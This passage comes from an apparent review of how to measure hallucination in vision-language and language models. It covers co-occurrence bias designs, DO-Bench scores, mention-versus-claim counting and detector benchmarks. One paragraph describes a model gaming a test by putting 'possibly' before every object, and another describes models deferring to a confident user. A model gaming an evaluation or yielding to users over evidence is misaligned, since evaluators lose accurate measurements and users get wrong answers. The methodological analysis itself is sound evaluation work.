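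*MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to parts of objects. Ten models tended to report a removed part as present, sometimes even when an external tool indicated it was missing.

These tests show that models mention objects that are expected but absent. They don't include matching images in which the same objects are absent but unexpected, so a model that mentions a computer mouse in many descriptions could fail on an image of a keyboard without a mouse for reasons unrelated to the keyboard.

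### Separating association from a habit of saying "yes"

A two-by-two design provides the missing comparison. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, and half are about absent ones. Within each group, half of the questions are about objects strongly associated with the scene, and the rest are about weakly associated ones. The table gives invented results for two models.

| Object | Model A says "yes" | Model B says "yes" |
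|---|---|---|
| Present, associated | 95% | 95% |
| Present, not associated | 95% | 75% |
| Absent, associated | 40% | 40% |
| Absent, not associated | 40% | 10% |

Model A often answers "yes" about absent objects, but its rate of "yes" answers doesn't depend on whether an object is associated with the scene. Model B answers "yes" more often about associated objects, by 20 percentage points when they are present and 30 when they are absent. The effect of association, averaged over present and absent objects, is therefore 0 points for A and 25 for B.

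Tests that use only two of the four groups can be misleading. Model A has an accuracy of 77.5% on each of the following tests, but B's accuracy varies. On an ordinary test, which mainly uses the first and last rows, B scores 92.5%. On a test that asks about absent but associated objects, as POPE's hardest version does, only the first and third rows are used, and B scores 77.5%, the same as A. If association always points to the wrong answer, as in the middle two rows, B scores 67.5%.

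Changes in percentages are hard to compare near 0% and 100%, where there is little room for change. The logarithm of the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers avoids this problem. For Model B, association raises this logarithm by ln(95/5) − ln(75/25), or 1.85, when the object is present and by ln(40/60) − ln(10/90), or 1.79, when it is absent. The 20-point and 30-point effects are therefore nearly the same size on this scale.

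Lan and colleagues used a similar measure for single questions, the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". After they blacked out the object, models usually still favoured "yes", but less strongly. Accuracy alone would hide most of that change.

The four groups have to be equally hard in other respects. The same object should appear in each group, so that the test compares a fork beside a plate with an equally visible fork on a bookshelf. Researchers should use PMI to measure association, preferably in the model's own training data, and check the labels for all four groups by hand.

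The design also works for facts. An evaluator could ask a model whether a person was born in a particular city, using true and false cities that are strongly or weakly associated with that person. The number of training documents that state the true birthplace should be similar across the groups. Otherwise the evaluator again couldn't separate the effect of a strong association from the effect of a well-documented fact.

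### Finding the cause of an error

The two-by-two design can show that association affects a model's answers, but a model may also rely on association to guess when it can't see an object. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate poor vision from the influence of expectations. Each of its 124 generated scenes contains one object that is out of place and lacks another that would normally be there. It asks ten questions about each scene, changing one influence at a time.

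To test vision, they crop the image to the out-of-place object and its neighbours, then to the object alone. To test the influence of words, they keep the full image and add a statement before the question. The user suspects, believes or is certain that the object is absent. Two scores summarise the results:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − average percentage of present objects missed in the two cropped views

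PriorRobust = 100 − ½ × (average misses + average false "yes" answers)

The averages in the second formula are percentages over four levels, from no statement to "certain", with the first and last levels counting half as much as the others.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
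| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

All five models recognised most objects in the cropped images, but they differed greatly on the second score. A single accuracy figure would combine these two abilities.

However, PriorRobust measures something other than learned co-occurrence. A model that gives in to a user who is "certain" may be deferring to the user. The score also includes errors made without any statement, so a model that errs 30% of the time at every level scores 70 even though the statements had no effect. The increase in errors over the first level would be a better measure. The results for absent objects are even harder to interpret. In every statement the paper prints, the user says the object is absent, which is true in these cases, yet the paper reports that stronger statements made several models answer "yes" more often.

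Cropping has a similar problem because it both enlarges the object and removes the scene that made the object unexpected. If the model then answers correctly, either change could be responsible. Researchers could test these changes separately by enlarging the whole image in one version and replacing only the surroundings in another. An improvement in the first version would suggest that the model had trouble seeing the object. An improvement in the second would suggest that it had relied on association, provided that the new surroundings don't make the object easier to see.

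A model may get a factual question wrong because it lacks the knowledge, just as it may get a visual question wrong because it misreads the image. Researchers can check whether it knows the answer by rewording the question and by asking about each fact separately, as with Einstein's and Witten's prizes. If the model does know the answer, they still need to test whether removing the misleading clue corrects the error.

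### Counting claims instead of mentions

Free descriptions raise a different problem. CHAIR and similar measures count an error whenever a caption names an absent object, even if the caption doesn't claim that the object is there. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, describe four kinds of mention that make no such claim:

- purpose, as in "a bench for people to sit on"
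- depiction, as in "a painting of a ship"
- negation, as in "no cars are visible"
- hedging, as in "possibly a remote control"

Researchers collected 25,497 mentions of objects in captions from five models. Of the mentions that did not claim an object was present, CHAIR counted about half as hallucinations. THRONE, a newer measure that uses a language model to judge whether a caption implies an object is present, did no better overall. It handled negation well but still counted more than half of the hedges and depictions as hallucinations.

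Counting mentions without a claim as hallucinations mattered little for older models, because they made many real errors. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, such mentions made up only about 2% of the objects that CHAIR counted as hallucinated. In the four newer models, the share was 28% to 37%. For every 1,000 objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentions, about 50 are mentions without a claim, and CHAIR counts 25 of these as errors. The other 950 include about 63 real hallucinations, of which CHAIR counts 43. More than a third of the 68 errors it counts are therefore not real hallucinations.

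Hedges are especially important here because a hedged error isn't a confabulation. If a test penalizes "possibly a remote control" as much as "a remote control" when no remote control is present, developers who train a model to improve its score will teach it to stop expressing doubt. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" create the same incentive. But if a test ignores hedged objects, a model could avoid penalties by putting "possibly" before every object. A test could instead count hedged objects separately and report how often they are present.

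These labels still depend partly on judgement. GPT-4o classified mentions by whether they made a claim, and two people who checked 250 of them agreed with it about 91% of the time. Hsu and colleagues also left out about 45% of the initial candidates because they were compound words, such as "hot dog", or fitted none of the four kinds.

Hallucination detectors make the same mistake. All 12 that the researchers tested flagged some mentions that made no claim. Detectors that score each mention did this at rates from 14% to 80%. Adding about 100 such mentions to the training data nearly solved the problem for LLaVA-1.5. The newer models needed five to ten times as many examples, and their detectors then caught fewer real hallucinations.

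Tests of detectors also become outdated quickly if all their examples come from a few models. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that adds errors written by people, which don't depend on any model. When the best systems marked the errors in an answer, their average overlap with the human annotations was 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. Human-written errors are useful for comparing detectors over time, but they can't show which associations a model has learned.

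### What a test should report

A single accuracy figure can't separate the explanations for an error. A more informative test would report the following:

- The score of a baseline that uses only co-occurrence counts, since such a baseline matched GPT-J on factual questions. Where counts aren't available, a model that sees only the text can serve instead. In *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), large vision-language models estimated real-world measurements from single photographs. They beat a text-only version of ChatGPT 5.5 on one set of images but not on the other.
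- Results at each level of association, for questions where it points to the right answer and for questions where it points to a wrong one. Facts in each group should be about equally common in the training data.
- Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as separate figures, along with any penalty stated in the instructions. For yes-or-no questions, the test should also give the share of "yes" answers. Merely offering an "unknown" option may not be enough. When Lan and colleagues removed the image altogether, none of seven models chose that option more than 11% of the time.
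- The model's confidence in its wrong answers at each level of association, measured by their probability and by agreement across repeated samples.
- What happens to wrong answers when researchers weaken the association, including how many become right and how many change to a different wrong answer.
- The error rate of the answer key in each group of questions. Co-occurring objects had the least reliable "absent" labels in POPE, and outdated registries and confusion over module names inflated the count of invented packages.
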